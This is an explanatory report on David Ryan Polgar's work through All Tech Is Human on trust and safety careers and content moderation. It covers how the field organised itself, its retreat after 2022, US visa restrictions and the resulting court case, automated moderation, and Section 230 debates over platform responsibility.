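# David Ryan Polgar on trust and safety as a profession and on content moderation

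## Trust and safety work, and David Ryan Polgar's part in it

David Ryan Polgar is a writer and speaker on the ethics of technology. In 2018 he founded All Tech Is Human, a US nonprofit that connects people who work on technology's effects on society. Much of his public work concerns trust and safety, the work of dealing with harmful content and conduct on online services. He has written columns on what social media companies should be held responsible for, his organisation runs a career programme for newcomers to the field, and he has advised companies including TikTok. His main columns date from 2020 to 2022, when people in the field were founding associations and holding its first conferences. Since then companies have cut back on trust and safety, and the US government has treated some of this work as censorship.

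### What the work consists of

In *Trust & Safety*, All Tech Is Human defines trust and safety broadly, as whatever an organisation does to protect its users, employees and others from harm. This covers fraud and harassment as well as harmful posts. The organisation's list of job titles includes a fraud investigator, a machine learning engineer who works on account integrity, a product manager for content safety and a senior manager of moderation operations. Content moderation is the narrower task of deciding which posts and accounts a service removes, restricts, labels or leaves up.

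Suppose someone opens an account using a well-known investor's name and photograph and messages strangers, offering to double their savings. One of them reports the account. A reviewer checks it against the company's community guidelines, the published rules on what users may post and do, and removes it for fraud. The owner appeals, saying the account was a parody. A second reviewer reads the messages, decides they aren't parody because they ask for bank details, and upholds the removal.

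Both reviewers were moderating content, which is one part of trust and safety. The field also includes the people who wrote the rule on fraud, decided how it treats parody, and built the report button and the appeal form. It includes the investigator who may now look for the same person's other accounts, and the engineer who may limit how many strangers a new account can message in a day. The engineer's limit might prevent more losses than the removal did, without anyone having to judge a post.

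Moderation is the part of trust and safety work that draws political attention. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026), a service can leave a post up, push it far down a feed, attach a warning or take it down, and it makes such choices continuously, across millions of items a day. X leaves up even graphic material if the user labels it and does not display it prominently, while Bluesky, a smaller network, sets a minimum standard and lets users subscribe to independent labelling services that decide much of what they see.

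*The Future of Trust & Safety*, from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's membership body, acknowledges that a company that moderates to reduce harm to one user may be accused of stifling another. The court put it more bluntly: "One person's content moderation, in the end, is another's censorship."

### How the field organised itself

Companies developed this work with little guidance from the law. Under Section 230, a US provision from 1996, courts generally do not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It protects services that moderate but does not specify how they should do so. *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (Jackson, 2025) summarises a history of what happened next, written by law professors Danielle Keats Citron and Ari Ezra Waldman. Companies built their own rules and procedures, watched their competitors, and changed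 course when users, advertisers, journalists or politicians pressured them. Twitter began with a libertarian approach and ended up with detailed community guidelines. By the mid-2010s, the largest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work.

The outside bodies came later, most of them within about two years. TSPA was formed in 2020, which All Tech Is Human called a milestone for the field in an earlier version of *Trust & Safety*. TSPA's members are individual practitioners, and it has produced a curriculum that explains what the various teams do. In 2021 two former Facebook employees founded the Integrity Institute for "integrity workers", a term for much the same people. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, recalls 2022 as a high point for the field, when TSPA launched TrustCon, a conference for professionals, and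 a first research conference at Stanford followed almost immediately.

Unlike these, the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership has companies as its members. They have agreed on a framework of best practices and on criteria for evaluating trust and safety work at major technology companies, and they cite cybersecurity as a discipline that matured in this way. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, hosted a consortium of professionals who assembled a 13-part set of readings, slides and lectures so that more people could teach trust and safety. An academic journal, the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, also began at Stanford.

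Within a few years, people in trust and safety had colleagues outside their own firm, things to read and somewhere to meet, though none of these bodies could make a company keep its staff.

### Polgar and All Tech Is Human

Polgar came to the subject from law and education, and had been writing about the social effects of technology since 2012, according to Information Age's *Considering the ethics of tech for a more responsible future*. He has had some contact with trust and safety work. His World Economic Forum contributor profile, *David Ryan Polgar*, lists him as "Trust & Safety for Friendbase", a virtual world for teenagers, but gives no dates or duties. The other roles in his public biographies are founder, writer, speaker and adviser.

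Polgar founded All Tech Is Human because he saw three failings in how people deal with technology's social problems. According to the organisation's *David Ryan Polgar*, deliberation moves far more slowly than innovation, a few prominent voices are heard while hundreds of civil society groups and researchers are not, and the people who take part are too alike in background. His remedy was to bring more people together. The organisation holds gatherings in New York, San Francisco, Washington and London, runs a mentorship scheme and a job board, and publishes an annual guide to responsible tech, its umbrella term for work that aims to align technology with the public interest. Trust and safety is one branch of that work.

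Within that branch, the organisation has led a working group that wrote training resources and has partnered with the United Nations Development Programme on the integrity of information around elections. Its events also bring together people from companies and regulators. A London panel on child safety policy in July 2025 included a Meta policy director and a principal from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Polgar's colleagues do much of this work. Sandra Khalil, who leads on trust and safety, moderated the organisation's discussion of the field's future in Washington in June 2025, and Polgar gave a short introduction.

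The community has grown quickly, by the organisation's own count. All Tech Is Human's *Building the Next Generation of Trust and Safety Professionals* reported in June 2023 that almost 6,000 people in more than 70 countries were in its channel on the messaging service Slack. The organisation's current trust and safety page gives a figure of over 10,000. The All Tech Is Human announcement *Responsible Tech Summit to happen on October 27, 2025 at SVA Theatre* gives over 12,000 in 105 countries, and SXSW London's undated speaker biography, *David Polgar*, gives more than 14,000 in 115.

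Nobody outside the organisation appears to have checked these numbers. They cover everyone interested in responsible tech, so the number who work in trust and safety must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. People apply to join the Slack channel, and a member who never posts again presumably still counts. The figures are decent evidence that Polgar has built a large network, but they don't show how active its members are or whether it has changed anything at a company.

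Polgar joined TikTok's US Content Advisory Council in March 2020, according to *David Ryan Polgar*, a profile from the Family Online Safety Institute. The profile also lists him as an expert adviser to a World Economic Forum coalition on digital safety and a monthly contributor to Built In, a technology careers site. All Tech Is Human's profile of him also lists a seat on the trust and safety council of Teleperformance, an outsourcing company. It describes both this seat and the TikTok one as current, but it is undated, so either may have lapsed.

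### The retreat after 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, later renamed it X, and dismantled most of its moderation operation. *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, argues that his example encouraged Mark Zuckerberg to follow at Meta, on a smaller scale and more cautiously. In January 2025 Meta replaced outside fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users, and trimmed its rules on speech. Other technology companies also laid off trust and safety staff, though it is unclear how many people lost their jobs across the industry. As evidence of harm, Platformer cites NBC's finding that hundreds of posts an hour on X advertised child sexual abuse material after X parted with the vendor that had helped to detect it. X told NBC that it would use its own technology.

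Observers disagree about the cause. According to Jackson, Citron and Waldman think money explains only part of it. They fear that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online services on moderation, explanation, appeal and risk, are turning the work into paperwork, and that specialists now ask how to satisfy the law instead of how to make a service safer. Some staff have noticed the same thing. One worker quoted in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* said the question today is often how to do the minimum needed to avoid a fine.

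Jackson doesn't think compliance can explain the worst problems, such as floods of AI spam, non-consensual nudity and violent hate speech. He thinks they come from companies that have stopped worrying about consequences, and he faults Citron and Waldman for not bringing up politics until late in their argument. He seems right about X and Meta, since no European rule required either company to loosen its policies. The compliance argument fits better where a company has kept its trust and safety team but changed the team's purpose.

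The field had been under political pressure for some time. In 2023 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, on the theory that its research on disinformation was censorship. The observatory, one of the places where the field had organised itself, lost its funding and leadership under the strain of that inquiry and private lawsuits, and it had wound down by mid-2024.

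The government then turned to immigration law. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. The internal memorandum behind the announcement also covered any foreign national "responsible for, or complicit in" censorship, and their immediate families. On 2 December the State Department sent its missions a cable about H-1B visas, which US technology companies use to hire many of their foreign specialists. In the cable, the department told consular officers to search applicants' résumés and LinkedIn profiles for work in content moderation, fact-checking, compliance or online safety, according to a Reuters report, *Trump administration orders enhanced vetting for applicants of H-1B visa* (Pamuk, 2025).

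It is less clear what officers were to do next, because the government has acknowledged the cable but never released it. In the passage Reuters quoted, they were to seek a refusal if they found evidence of complicity in censorship. In the court's account, which draws on an NPR report, involvement in the listed kinds of work was enough. By that account, the reviewer who removed the fake investor could face refusal just for doing that job, but would have little to fear under the wording Reuters quoted.

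Later that month Rubio barred five people from the United States. Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, had warned Musk of penalties under European law. The other four lead or work for organisations that study online hate, rate news sites for disinformation risk or help the targets of abuse. None of the five was on the list for moderating posts at a company. One of the four, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was a lawful permanent resident, and Rubio had already declared him deportable.

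The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has roughly 500 individual and organisational members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. It said that non-citizen members had narrowed their research and stayed away from conferences, and that it had suspended its own in-person events in the United States. The government replied that the policy was only a framework and that any consequences came from later decisions about individuals. On 14 July 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg sided with the coalition. He found that the State Department had decided work in content moderation could count as complicity in censorship. He also found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it burdened one side of a public debate. Raymond, reporting for Reuters, quoted his conclusion that non-citizens could reasonably think their status was at risk "simply because they work in content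 moderation".

Boasberg granted a stay, which suspends the policy while the case continues, but refused the coalition's request for a broader order against retaliation. The stay reaches beyond the coalition's members. The immigration law firm Fragomen reads it as protecting all visa applicants and holders who do or have done this kind of work, although the government's general review of applicants' social media goes on. The case, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, was still active in the autumn. The docket kept by the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the coalition, lists a further order of 4 November 2026 in the coalition's favour on what the stay covers.

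This is a large change from 2022 for someone deciding whether to enter the field. Non-citizens now have to consider whether a job in trust and safety could later count against them at a consulate, and a temporary order currently protects them.

### Where opinion divides

Polgar's work touches on three disputes, and the retreat has sharpened each of them. One is whether trust and safety is a profession. His SXSW London biography credits his guide and job board with helping to professionalise responsible tech, and the wider field has acquired associations, a curriculum and conferences. But professionalisation also involves recognised authority, and *Trust and Safety*, a study based on interviews with people in the work, found that they lack the visibility, resources and authority to do it meaningfully, and that many companies are giving it lower priority. Citron and Waldman suggest a union,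 which would bargain over job security, whereas a professional association mostly offers training and contact with peers.

People also disagree about what companies owe the public. Some believe services suppress lawful speech, while others believe they let lies and harassment spread until someone gets hurt. Section 230 leaves most of the choice to the companies, and Citron and Waldman argue that the practices that developed under it served corporate interests and not necessarily the public's. Polgar argued in his columns that companies should take more responsibility, which puts him closer to those who want them to do more about lies and harassment.

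Polgar has sat on two advisory councils, which are groups of outside experts that a company consults but need not obey. Jackson credits social pressure and the threat of regulation with many of the field's most important gains over the past fifteen years. If he is right, outsiders can influence companies, but the outsiders he has in mind could cost a company money or get it regulated. An adviser chosen by the company can usually do neither.

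## How people enter trust and safety, and whether it is a profession

In *How Do You Launch a Career in Trust and Safety?*, Polgar (2022) advises people who want to work in the field. He wrote it in May, five months before Elon Musk bought Twitter. He describes the job as a balance between too much censorship and too much harm, and illustrates the difficulty with a Knight-Ipsos survey of more than 4,000 American adults. Most of them supported free expression, whatever their party, but only 30% thought that spreading misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines was a legitimate use of First Amendment rights. A company could therefore claim public support either for removing such posts or for leaving them up.

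Polgar thinks the hardest part of a trust and safety career is getting into it. Employers had not settled on job descriptions, qualifications or a usual path to promotion, whereas someone who wants to design user interfaces knows what to study and what the job will involve. The field had also grown quickly. When Charlotte Willner joined Facebook in 2007, she was one of a handful of people who reviewed content, and the rules were one page long. By 2022 she was running TSPA, which estimated that more than 100,000 people worked in the field.

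For All Tech Is Human, Polgar interviewed dozens of people who work in trust and safety, and many told him they had followed a "non-linear career path". He came to see this as an advantage because trust and safety staff deal with many departments. A YouTube job advertisement he quotes lists legal, operations, public policy, product management and engineering. He therefore thinks employers reward people who have worked in several sectors and who take the humanities as seriously as the technology.

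The interviews don't quite prove that. Polgar interviewed people who already had jobs in the field, at a time when there was hardly any direct route into it, so most of them would have had winding careers whether or not that helped them. He would also have needed to interview people whom companies had turned down.

Later research confirms the variety of backgrounds. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety staff, most of whom had been managers or directors at some point. Of the 27 who mentioned what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law. People who joined in the early years tended to enter the field by accident, while recent entrants were more likely to have chosen it.

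Polgar advises newcomers to join the field's communities, take online courses such as TSPA's curriculum, and present a mixed background as an asset instead of apologising for it. He also warns them about "political landmines" and the stress of seeing material that nobody should have to see.

Both warnings have held up. The political risk now extends to visas, and one of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said most of her team worked under aliases. Others described hypervigilance and despair after repeated exposure to disturbing material, though one said images of child abuse affected her less than they did her colleagues. Evans (2025), in *Advancing Trust & Safety*, a report for the children's rights organisation 5Rights, lists lawsuits over trauma that moderators have brought against Meta, Google, TikTok, OpenAI and Reddit. Polgar left out the strain of being responsible for users' safety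 without much authority, which Shulruff and Menking's interviewees also described.

### What All Tech Is Human offers newcomers

In June 2023, after a year of upheaval at technology companies, All Tech Is Human announced five initiatives for people starting out in trust and safety. It offers free reports on careers, which draw on more than 500 interviews, and an online hub of readings. Newcomers can meet established staff at monthly gatherings in New York, on livestreams and on Slack, and can get advice through a free mentorship programme. They can also submit their experience to a talent pool, and the organisation's staff try to match them with employers. Separately, the organisation has a job board and has published a short guide to building a career in trust and safety.

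All Tech Is Human's mentorship programme has served over 1,000 people since 2021, according to the organisation's *Building the Future of Responsible Tech*. The 2023 round had 375 mentees and 115 volunteer mentors (*Tech Policy Mentors in the 2023 Responsible Tech Mentorship Program*, 2023). Only some of the mentees were heading for trust and safety. In a later round, described in *Livestreams, gatherings, working groups*, ethical AI and tech policy were again the most popular interests, and most applicants wanted to learn how to move into responsible tech from another field.

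The New York gathering on 14 May 2024 dealt with careers directly. Soeth, then the organisation's head of trust and safety, wrote up its careers panel in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Trust & Safety Leaders*. The panellists talked mostly about skills that carry over from other work. Eirliani Abdul Rahman, a former diplomat, compared pitching a project to different departments with tailoring a message for a president or prime minister. Jacob Silver of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said that people could learn to work with data without becoming technical specialists. The 2025 events in Washington and London were about policy rather than careers, though a newcomer could have learned about regulation there and perhaps met someone from Google or Meta.

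Soeth's story shows why meeting people might matter more than anything on a reading list. In *Building a Career in Trust & Safety*, he recalls applying for ten roles while working as a schoolteacher. He was usually told that a teacher couldn't keep up with the pace of a technology company. Then someone he had worked with became head of trust and safety at TikTok. Soeth asked about a role and was hired after six weeks of interviews. Once he worked in the industry, people told him how useful a teaching background must be.

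### What the organisation's own figures show

According to All Tech Is Human's job board, 32% of trust and safety roles ask for three to four years' experience, 37% for five to six years and 32% for seven to nine. Those shares add up to 101% because of rounding, so they leave almost no roles for beginners or for people with ten years' experience or more. Companies do hire directors, so the figures probably omit some listings. The organisation doesn't say how many jobs the figures cover or when they were listed, and the outsourcing firms that employ many moderators may advertise elsewhere.

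Even so, a graduate who followed Polgar's advice, took the courses and joined the communities would find very few jobs on this board to apply for. A lawyer or police investigator with six years of experience might do better, if employers count work outside the field.

Many people who try to enter the field don't seem to succeed. *Decoding the Responsible Tech Job Market* summarises 200 responses to the organisation's 2026 survey of its talent pool. Most respondents were changing careers, from nonprofits, government, law, universities and design. They complained less about pay than about finding suitable roles and getting noticed, and many believed that software or recruiters rejected them for having the wrong previous job titles. They wanted introductions, mentors and conversations with recruiters more than further reading, and were interested in certificates only if they led to jobs. Respondents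 outside the United States were frustrated that so many roles required living in the US, Britain or Ireland.

This fits Soeth's experience and suggests that Polgar was right to build his organisation around contact between people. It also complicates his 2022 advice to newcomers that a varied background was an advantage, because four years later people with such backgrounds were telling his organisation that employers screened them out. The layoffs had changed the market in between, and a practitioner quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Through to Thriving* described strong professionals without jobs. A career changer may now be competing with people who have done the same work for ten years.

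The survey's respondents had chosen to join a talent pool, which helps explain why they asked for personalised job matching more than any other service. People who had found work without help, or given up, were less likely to answer. All Tech Is Human published the results while starting a partnership with Highspring, a recruitment company that specialises in trust and safety and responsible AI, and both organisations benefit if candidates want matching. The write-up gives no percentages for any of its nine findings.

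All Tech Is Human doesn't appear to have published a count of people who found jobs through its mentorship programme. It says that "many" of its mentees have gone on to careers in responsible tech, and it describes a talent pool of thousands without saying how many of them employers have hired. Even a good placement figure would need a comparison with similar people who never joined, since people who apply for a mentor are probably more determined than average. The evidence so far shows strong demand for the programme but very little about its results.

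### Is it a profession?

Polgar calls trust and safety a profession in his column but doesn't argue that it is one. Shulruff and Menking say it arguably doesn't qualify yet, because it requires no formal education, training or licence. They add that the distinction between an occupation and a profession has become less clear since TSPA appeared and universities began to offer courses.

Whether trust and safety is a profession also depends on who is counted as part of it. Shulruff and Menking say that most trust and safety professionals are not content moderators, while Evans says that moderators are the largest group. They seem to be counting different people. Shulruff and Menking reserve the word "professional" for employees of technology companies, while Evans includes the contractors who do much of the reviewing, often for lower pay and in worse conditions. Limiting the profession to company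 employees would exclude these contractors, who have the least protection.

Evans, who has worked at TikTok and as a film regulator, is more interested in what professional status could give trust and safety staff than in whether the field qualifies as a profession. She wants law and professional codes to require staff to act in the interests of users and society, even against the company's commercial interests. They would be able to delay or stop a product they considered unsafe. Their leader would report directly to the chief executive, bonuses would not depend on growth, and the company would keep a written record whenever it rejected the staff's advice.

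Evans compares trust and safety staff with accountants, who sign off the accounts of the companies that pay them. A code of practice helps an accountant refuse an improper request, because breaking the code can end a career. Trust and safety staff have no similar code to cite. Evans also cites research for the British government which found that product teams consulted them at the design stage only 52% of the time.

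She names All Tech Is Human among the bodies that have given the field an identity, but says they do not appear to set professional standards, define qualifications or bargain over pay. Sahar Massachi of the Integrity Institute made the same complaint more sharply in 2024, saying "We don't just need to be hired, we need to be powerful", whereas Polgar's programme focuses mostly on getting people hired.

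Researchers disagree about what trust and safety staff do now, so it's unclear whether a duty to the public would change how they work. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees most often said they were there to protect users. An earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews and observation of a group drawn from several companies, concluded that staff mainly protect their employers. People tend to describe their own motives kindly, so the interviews alone aren't enough to settle the question. If Denyer Willis is right, Evans is asking for a different job, not just a stronger version of the existing one.

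Some practitioners think the work is becoming less like a vocation. Matheus Bevilacqua, formerly of Uber and Zoom, spoke to Platformer about doing the minimum to avoid a fine and complained that the old vision had been "hollowed out". Another worker, at a large company, disagreed, arguing that the Digital Services Act raises the minimum standard without preventing companies from doing more, and that the idealism people were mourning hadn't worked anyway.

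The second worker has the stronger argument about authority. A manager can overrule a colleague who says a feature is dangerous more easily than one who says it is illegal. Bevilacqua's complaint still matters, because independent judgement is a large part of what people usually mean by a profession, and someone whose whole job is to satisfy a regulator doesn't exercise much of it.

### The 2025 standard

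Trust and safety has had an international standard since June 2025, but it applies to companies, not to the people they employ. ISO/IEC's *The safe framework* (2025) began as a document by the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, the industry group, and the two standards bodies then adopted it. Its five commitments cover how a company develops a product, governs it, enforces rules on it, improves it and is transparent about it. Companies can meet each commitment in their own way, on the reasoning that a practice that works for one service may not suit another.

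The standard also recommends a way for a company to check its own work. The company first decides which product to examine. The company's size and the product's impact then suggest one of three levels of assessment, so a small forum would need less scrutiny than a large social network. The assessors gather information, test the company's practices and write a report.

That report is for internal use. Recommendations on reporting the results publicly are outside the standard's scope, so a company could follow it closely without outsiders learning how well it did. Tews (2026) argues in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* that a shared standard gives companies and governments a common language, which seems to be its main use. The standard gives a trust and safety manager a respectable document to cite in a budget meeting, but not the power to stop a launch, which is what Evans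 wants.

### Can entry stay open?

Professional standards could shut out the people Polgar wants to bring in. If employers required a particular degree, a teacher like Soeth would have had to go back to university before applying. Evans calls the varied backgrounds of people in the field a strength, but points out that nobody has agreed on the minimum skills for each role, or even on how long a new moderator should work under supervision before deciding alone what to remove. She proposes minimum requirements for entry and continued training afterwards.

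These aims conflict only if the requirements are credentials that people need before they can be hired. Supervision for new staff, a code of conduct and regular training all apply after hiring, so they would keep nobody out. A skills test might even help career changers by giving them something to show a recruiter who doesn't recognise their job title. A compulsory course would be riskier because, as Evans notes, the existing entry-level courses are mostly available in the United States, and people outside it already feel neglected.

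Enforcement is the harder problem. If a doctor refuses to break the rules, a hospital can't replace them with someone who has no licence, but a social media company can replace a policy manager with anyone it likes. Only the law could change that, and a government that licensed content moderators would be choosing who decides what people may post. Few people would want their political opponents to have that power. Rules on reporting lines and written records, which Evans also proposes, would avoid this because they bind the company but still let it hire whomever it wants.

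### What automated moderation leaves for people

This assumes that there will be jobs to enter. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) states that 97% of detections of potentially violating content across major services are automated, and that more than half of removal decisions are fully automated. PwC attributes these figures to an analysis of the EU's transparency database, but doesn't name or date the analysis.

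The figure appears to come from ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025). ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, examined 57.4 million decisions from one day, 31 July 2024. Under the Digital Services Act, online services must submit a statement of reasons to the database whenever they remove or restrict something. The 97% is therefore a share of the cases in which a company took action, and excludes harmful posts that nobody noticed and false alarms that a reviewer dismissed.

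Detection is also only the first step. If software had flagged the fake investor's account in the earlier example and a reviewer had removed it, the case would count as automated detection even though a person made the decision. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, which regroups the same data by company and month, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the totals. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, so the 97% may reflect shopping listings more than hate speech.

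In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed a lower figure, with 43% of decisions fully automated among 3.8 billion statements from 367 services over the previous six months. The difference doesn't mean that automation has declined, because ITIF looked at one day and the mix of companies changes. But roughly 12 million decisions a day were not fully automated, so people presumably still had some part in many of them.

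PwC expects routine review to level off and then shrink, leaving people to handle unusual cases and appeals, check how well the AI systems perform, and try to break those systems before abusers do. It also expects more demand for specialists, such as pharmacologists who can judge whether a chatbot's answer about a drug is dangerous. PwC, which advises companies on this kind of reorganisation, gives no estimate of the number of jobs. It concedes that AI is not always cheaper than human reviewers.

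Correcting mistakes certainly creates work. Companies reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in the Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), although it is unclear from that total how many of the reversals a person made. The unusual cases may not stay with people either, because AI systems keep improving and a case that needs a specialist this year may be routine for a model next year.

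If PwC is right about the direction, the change favours the people Polgar had in mind, who bring knowledge from another occupation, but hurts beginners. More than a third of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had worked in content moderation or customer service, and many of them went on to write policy or run teams. If companies automate most of that work, they will have to find another way to train the people who decide appeals and check the automated systems.

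## What social media companies should answer for

Trust and safety staff mostly enforce their employer's rules, and other people in the company design the service's ranking system. In several columns for Built In, Polgar tries to work out how much of what happens on such a service is the company's responsibility.

### The springboard argument

Polgar (2022), in *Social Media Isn’t a Platform. So What Is It?*, starts with the word "platform". He thinks it suggests that the company is neutral and only supplies a stage for speakers. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has publicly said that his company isn't neutral, and Polgar believes him.

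He doesn't want to call the companies publishers either. A publisher edits and checks material before releasing it, and a court can hold it liable for an author's defamatory statement as though it had made the statement itself. A social media company releases almost everything as soon as users post it, except what its software catches immediately, and reviews some of it afterwards.

The company does control how far a post travels. Its employees decide what the ranking algorithm promotes, and users learn what does well and adapt. Polgar quotes researchers at the Leibniz Institute for the Social Sciences in Germany, who warn that anyone studying behaviour on social media is partly studying the algorithms. He therefore proposes the word "springboard". The company's policies and algorithms are the springs, and its responsibility should fall somewhere between a phone company's and a publisher's.

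Suppose the fake investor from the earlier example posts a video promising to double people's savings. Ten followers watch it to the end, so the algorithm shows it to two million strangers. Polgar would say that the company should answer for showing it to those strangers, whereas someone who thinks of the service as a platform will blame the fraudster for everything.

Scholars before Polgar had made many of the same arguments. In *Platforms Are Not Intermediaries*, Gillespie (2018) argued that social media companies had claimed to be mere conduits for more than a decade, partly because their founders believed it and partly to avoid liability, while they shaped and censored public discourse. Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell, wrote mainly about moderation, whereas Polgar puts more emphasis on ranking. Gillespie is also more critical of the public, who complain both when moderators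 step in and when they don't.

Gillespie made this argument while still calling the companies platforms, so it doesn't seem to need a new name for them. Polgar's evidence that names matter is a 2017 poll in which 66% of Americans opposed an "estate tax" and 78% opposed a "death tax", which is the same tax. The poll shows that a label can change opinion, but "death tax" is a campaign phrase, and the people it persuaded didn't understand the tax any better.

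### Which duties would follow

Polgar wants people to concentrate on fixing the structure through which content spreads, but in the column he doesn't name a specific duty or say who would enforce one. Such a fix could mean anything from a warning label to a ban on ranking posts by engagement.

American law already has a category between the phone company and the publisher. Under distributor liability, a company is immune until someone notifies it that particular material is unlawful. It must then remove the material within a set time or risk a lawsuit. In a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Yale law professor Jack Balkin recommended this rule for paid advertisements and for intimate images posted without consent. He would keep immunity as the general rule, because companies that fear a lawsuit over any post will remove too many, since they have little reason to defend speech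 that isn't their own.

Distributor liability, however, depends on what the company knew, not on how widely it spread the material. With the investor's video, the duty would begin only when somebody reported it, perhaps after two million people had watched. A duty closer to Polgar's idea would apply to the recommendation. The company might have to verify an account before its algorithm showed that account's financial promotions to strangers. A regulator could check whether a company followed such a rule, but the rule would also slow down honest financial advisers, and Polgar hasn't said how much delay he would accept.

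### Section 230 and editorial freedom

In the United States, Section 230 and the First Amendment are obstacles to any such duty. Polgar thinks the early web's image as a neutral intermediary shaped Section 230, which left companies with a right to moderate but no responsibility to do so. He is broadly right about the result, but the history differs from his account.

*I Built This Algo Brick By Brick* (Kazaryan, 2025) explains that a court had treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it tried to moderate, so a company could reduce its legal risk by not moderating. Congress passed Section 230 to reverse that. The law shields services from liability as publishers and protects their good-faith decisions to restrict material they consider objectionable. Congress wanted services to be free to take sides against some material, and did not assume they were neutral.

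Courts then read the law broadly. In *Zeran v. AOL*, judges refused to hold AOL liable, even as a distributor, for a user's false messages that someone had reported to the company. In *Force v. Facebook* and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, two appeals courts extended the protection to algorithmic recommendations. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether those two courts were right.

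Kazaryan, a legal fellow at the think tank the Future of Free Speech, also argues that ranking and removing posts are editorial decisions, which the First Amendment protects as it protects a newspaper's choice of articles. The main support for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large services could filter, rank and label posts and required them to explain removals to users. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws.

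The justices sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't worked out everything the laws covered, such as direct messages. But the majority also explained why Texas would probably lose over the main feeds. It compared Facebook and YouTube to newspapers and parade organisers. A company that compiles other people's speech into its own product makes expressive choices, even if it leaves out very little, and a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of views.

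The majority agreed with Polgar that the companies' algorithms carry out the companies' preferences. He infers from this that the companies have a responsibility, and the justices inferred that they have a right, but they can have both. A newspaper has editorial freedom and is also liable for libel, whereas Section 230 lets social media companies have that freedom without most of the liability. This seems to be Polgar's real complaint, although he doesn't put it that way.

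Kazaryan defends the arrangement by arguing that without it, companies would either leave everything up or remove anything risky, and users would lose either way. The argument is persuasive for the millions of posts that nobody at a company has looked at, but less so for a video that the company's own system has pushed to two million people.

The constitutional argument also has a gap. Kazaryan notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open whether the First Amendment covers an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour, with no human standards behind it. Kazaryan considers the question mostly theoretical, because people set the policies that guide today's algorithms. Still, a company that insists its feed merely gives people what they click on will find it harder to call the feed an editorial product.

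Judges now disagree over how the law treats recommendations. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) had already taken the opposite view to the court's on the statute. Also in August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from lawsuits. Mike Masnick objects, on Techdirt's *section 230* page, that the law mattered because it got baseless cases dismissed early.

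A Los Angeles case raises a question very close to Polgar's. After a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health, Meta asked the judge to overturn it. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, the company argued that she was addicted to what other people had posted and not to the services themselves. That distinction is hard to maintain if one accepts the springboard argument, because the company's algorithm chose what she saw next. Companies still win large cases, however. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court ruled in their favour in November 2026 over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo.

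### Social Media Democracy

Polgar's second proposal concerns how companies make decisions. In *Social Media Needs Better Governance to Survive*, Polgar (2022) observes that they have taken on the work of a government without wanting to. They make laws in the form of community guidelines, enforce them through content moderation, and interpret them, as Facebook does through its Oversight Board. He calls this "Social Media Democracy" and expects companies to adopt a democracy's safeguards too.

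Separate groups of people would write the rules, enforce them, and hear appeals. Users would learn exactly which rule they had broken and how to challenge the decision. The appeals process would be open enough for outsiders to see what the company allows and what it doesn't. Polgar also asks, without answering, whether the public might vote for the people who write a company's rules.

The column is dated 13 July 2022, but Polgar must have written it in November 2020, because he quotes Twitter's Jack Dorsey from "this week's Senate hearing" on censorship and the 2020 election. Built In seems to have put new dates on old columns. Its *Expert Contributors Articles* page lists his piece on "last week's attack" on the Capitol, which happened in January 2021, as updated in July 2022. The springboard column, dated 12 January 2022, may also be older, since he mentions a post from "January of this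 year", an odd way to describe the past few days. The dates on his other columns about social media companies fit the events he describes.

His case for notice and appeal has support from people who work in moderation. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, reports on workshops with 33 people who practise or study moderation. One participant said TikTok would remove a video for breaking its community guidelines without specifying which one. The user could press an appeal button and might later learn that the video was back up, but not what the supposed offence had been. A product manager at Meta said users don't have to agree with every decision, but have to respect how the company made it.

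The comparison with government is weaker when it comes to the separation of powers. Judges can rule against a president because the president can't dismiss them, but every department of a company answers to the same leadership. Balkin doubted the Oversight Board before it had heard a case. He pointed out that it would consider only a tiny fraction of Facebook's moderation and would have no authority over advertising or the use of personal data, which are how the company makes its money.

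### What Europe has made law

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, a month after Polgar wrote about Social Media Democracy. The Act gives users in the European Union several of the rights he described, though nothing suggests that he influenced it.

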